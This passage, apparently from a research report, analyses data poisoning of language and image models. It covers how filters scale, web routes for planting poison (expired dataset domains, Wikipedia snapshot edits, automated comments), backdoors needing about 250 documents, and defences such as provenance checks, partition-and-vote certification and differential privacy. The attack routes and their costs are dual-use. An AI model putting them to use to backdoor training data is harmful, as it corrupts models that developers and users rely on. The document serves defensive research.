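Every filter also flags some clean documents. The table is for a hypothetical filter that catches all the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, which average 1,680 tokens.

| Training documents | Clean documents flagged | Poison among flagged documents, if 250 are poisoned | Poison among flagged documents, if 0.1% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 7,100 | 3.4% | 50% |
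| 155 million | 155,000 | 0.16% | 50% |
| 19 billion | 19 million | 0.0013% | 50% |

If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, a reviewer would have to read about 30 flagged documents to find a poisoned one in the smallest corpus and about 76,000 in the largest. To keep this workload from growing, the developer needs a filter whose false-alarm rate falls as fast as the corpus grows.

A developer could delete everything flagged without reviewing it and lose only 0.1% of the clean text. But if the filter looks for unusual documents, the clean text lost will be mostly unusual documents, and by Feldman's argument a model needs some of those to learn rare facts. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that existing defences such as data filtering offer only minimal protection and make models less accurate.

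### What attackers can reach on the web

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an outsider could poison well-known datasets. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures. The $60 attack on LAION-400M mentioned earlier would have given the attacker control of about 40,000 images.

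In a local simulation, 1,000 poisoned images (0.00025% of that dataset) made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The attacker couldn't change the captions, so the team, with a budget of $1,000, looked for domains whose images already had suitable captions. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

Wikipedia was vulnerable because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower. They suggested holding each snapshot for a day so that moderators could correct it. A day's wait would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

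That is a fivefold reduction in the remaining vandalism. But English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles, so cutting the 6.5% estimate fivefold would still leave about 85,000 poisoned ones. A limit on how many edits one person can make may be more useful against an attack that needs only 250.

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues judged that the comment-section route described earlier was also practical, because automated posting could reach the hundreds of thousands of pages needed to plant 250 documents. The filters hardly distinguished planted comments from real ones, passing about 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the originals. Online advertisements didn't work as a route because the version of each page that Common Crawl saves doesn't include their text.

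Clean fine-tuning weakened the effect of poison that had entered the corpus. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the planted brand preference kept about 40% of its strength after fine-tuning in the smallest model, but less than 15% in the two largest.

### Defences at the source

| Defence | Number of poisoned documents | Poison's share of relevant data |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on documents per source | Falls if the attacker has few sources | Falls with the number |
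| Excluding text of doubtful origin | Falls | Usually falls |
| Removing duplicates | Falls if the poison repeats itself | May rise or fall |
| Adding clean counterexamples | Unchanged | Falls |
| Adding unrelated clean data | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |

If a developer accepts at most five documents from each website, an attacker with 250 documents needs 50 websites. The limit would hinder someone who buys a few expired domains with thousands of pages each, but not someone who leaves one comment on each of 250 other people's sites. Stopping that attacker requires a limit per author, which is hard to enforce when one person can open many accounts.

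*Provenance*, a record of where each piece of text came from, helps a developer treat risky text differently. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and comparing pages with older copies to find recent additions. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments in their sample, so better controls there could block many attacks made through comments. However, developers would also lose honest comments.

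For image datasets, the maintainer can publish a *cryptographic hash* of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now do this. But in one set of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their originals. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, even though many had probably just been resized or compressed.

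Carlini and colleagues also suggest trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. If the developer requires ten sites, an attacker who needs 250 examples must place 2,500 copies, but the developer loses every pair that appears on fewer than ten.

Removing duplicate documents made no difference in the tests by Graf and colleagues, probably because two pages with the same comment are still different pages. Comparing individual passages might catch the repeated comment, unless the attacker varies the wording. Removing duplicates also deletes clean copies, so poison with varied wording can end up as a larger share of the corpus.

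Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In an experiment by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. It may therefore work well against the gibberish backdoor that needs only 250 documents, but poorly against propaganda.

Counterexamples can work without removing any poison, as when German questions with English answers nearly erased Pythia's backdoor.

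### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that works without finding the poison:

1. Use a fixed formula to assign each training example to one of *S* parts, based only on the example's own contents.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all *S* models and return the most common answer.

Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose there are 1,000 parts and the models vote 620 to 380 for "cat" over "dog". Each vote that switches from "cat" to "dog" narrows the 240-vote gap by two, so 119 poisoned examples cannot change the answer and 120 can at most produce a tie, whatever they contain and however large the training set is. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different part.

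The guarantee cannot exceed *S*/2, so its growth depends on what the developer does with new data. The table assumes the same 62–38 split throughout.

| Training examples | Parts | Examples per part | Poison tolerated | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 120 | 0.012% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100,000 | About 120 | 0.00012% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | About 12,000 | 0.012% |

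If the developer fixes the number of parts, the guarantee still covers only a fixed number of poisoned examples, although better-trained models may agree more and raise that number towards 500. If the developer fixes the size of each part instead, an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, but the developer has to run 100,000 models to answer one question. Wang and colleagues note that, if the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, this defence is within a constant factor of the best possible when it uses the most data-efficient learner.

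Splitting the training data lowers accuracy because each model sees less of it. Levine and Feizi divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs into 50 parts and reached 70% accuracy. For half the test images, the method gave the right answer and guaranteed it against nine added or removed examples. With 250 parts, accuracy was 56% and the guarantee fell to five examples. With 1,000 parts of about 50 photographs each, accuracy was 45%. Handwritten digits are much easier to classify. With 1,200 parts of about 50 digits each, accuracy was 96% and the guarantee was 448 examples.

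In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested the method on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% when the training data was split into three parts and 18.3% when it was split into 16. They used smaller models for the parts, which made training faster overall, but 16 models still took about six to eight times as long as one to classify the test images.

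Their experiments also suggest that the count matters. Splitting a dataset leaves each part with about the same share of poisoned examples but fewer of them. If only the share mattered, splitting should have made no difference. When they stamped a black square on 32 training images, the backdoor worked 70% of the time in a single model, but only 23% of the time when they split the data into 16 parts with about two poisoned images each. With 1,281 poisoned images, or about 80 per part, it worked 99% of the time either way.

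The same might be true of language models. If it takes 250 documents to poison each of 16 models, an attacker whose documents fall evenly across the parts of the corpus needs about 4,000. That would be a useful gain for the defender, but the developer would have to pretrain 16 models, each on a sixteenth of the corpus.

### Guarantees for generated text

A language model's answer is harder to protect than a single label, because one changed word affects everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes a guarantee that the text won't change at all from a guarantee that an attacker can't force a particular harmful output.

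A defence can often withstand many more corrupted models if it only has to prevent a harmful answer than if it has to prevent any change to the answer. Suppose 1,000 models vote on the next word, with 400 votes for one harmless word, 350 for another and the remaining 250 scattered. If 26 models switch from the first word to the second, the answer changes. But to make a harmful word with no votes win, an attacker must switch 251 models, taking votes from both leaders until the harmful word overtakes them.

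Ghitu and Wicker applied their method to fine-tuning and preference training, and describe their guarantees as the first for language generation. Against practical backdoors, splitting and voting cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running so many models slows answers. Training only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker did not test the method on pretraining.

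### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the result of training, usually by adding random noise. Adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε measures how weak the protection is. Applying this limit once for each of *k* records gives *group privacy*, a limit of

e^(*k*ε).

Suppose the differential privacy parameter ε is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data has a 0.1% chance of behaving in a certain harmful way. Ten poisoned records can multiply that chance by at most 2.7, to 0.27%. For a hundred records, the maximum factor is about 22,000, which puts the limit far above 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that differential privacy can provide statistical guarantees in some limited poisoning settings.

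The formula doesn't contain *N*, but more data can allow a smaller ε. In a private average of scores from 0 to 100, the typical noise is about 100/(*N*ε). With 10,000 scores and ε = 0.1, that is 0.1 points. With a million scores, the developer can reduce ε to 0.001 without increasing the noise, and the factor of 2.7 then covers 1,000 poisoned records. As with splitting, the developer can use extra data to turn a guarantee against a fixed count into one against a fixed share.

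In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it pretrained using differential privacy, with ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At ε = 2, the bound on how much ten poisoned sequences can change the probability of an outcome is a factor of about 485 million, so the formal guarantee is no use against 250 poisoned documents. Private training may still weaken poison in practice, because it limits each example's influence, much as clipping limits a client's update in federated learning. Google reported that VaultGemma performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier.

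### How developers and official bodies state the threat

Researchers at AI companies and government bodies have used both counts and proportions since 2025. Souly and colleagues, who include staff of Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, argued that analysts should measure the threat by the number of poisoned examples, and called for defences that work at scale against a constant number. A year later, Hu and colleagues limited their attacker to 0.1% of the corpus. Two Anthropic researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, worked on both papers.

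The 2025 NIST survey uses different units of threat depending on the attacker's aim. It describes risks and defences but doesn't set a limit that developers must meet.

A percentage can also make a defence sound more general than it is. Ghitu and Wicker report guarantees for an agent's use of software tools when an attacker modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. But their method's guarantee covers up to a certain number of modified examples, and that number depends on the votes. If the dataset grew tenfold while the number of parts and the votes stayed the same, the guarantee would cover only 0.05% of the dataset.
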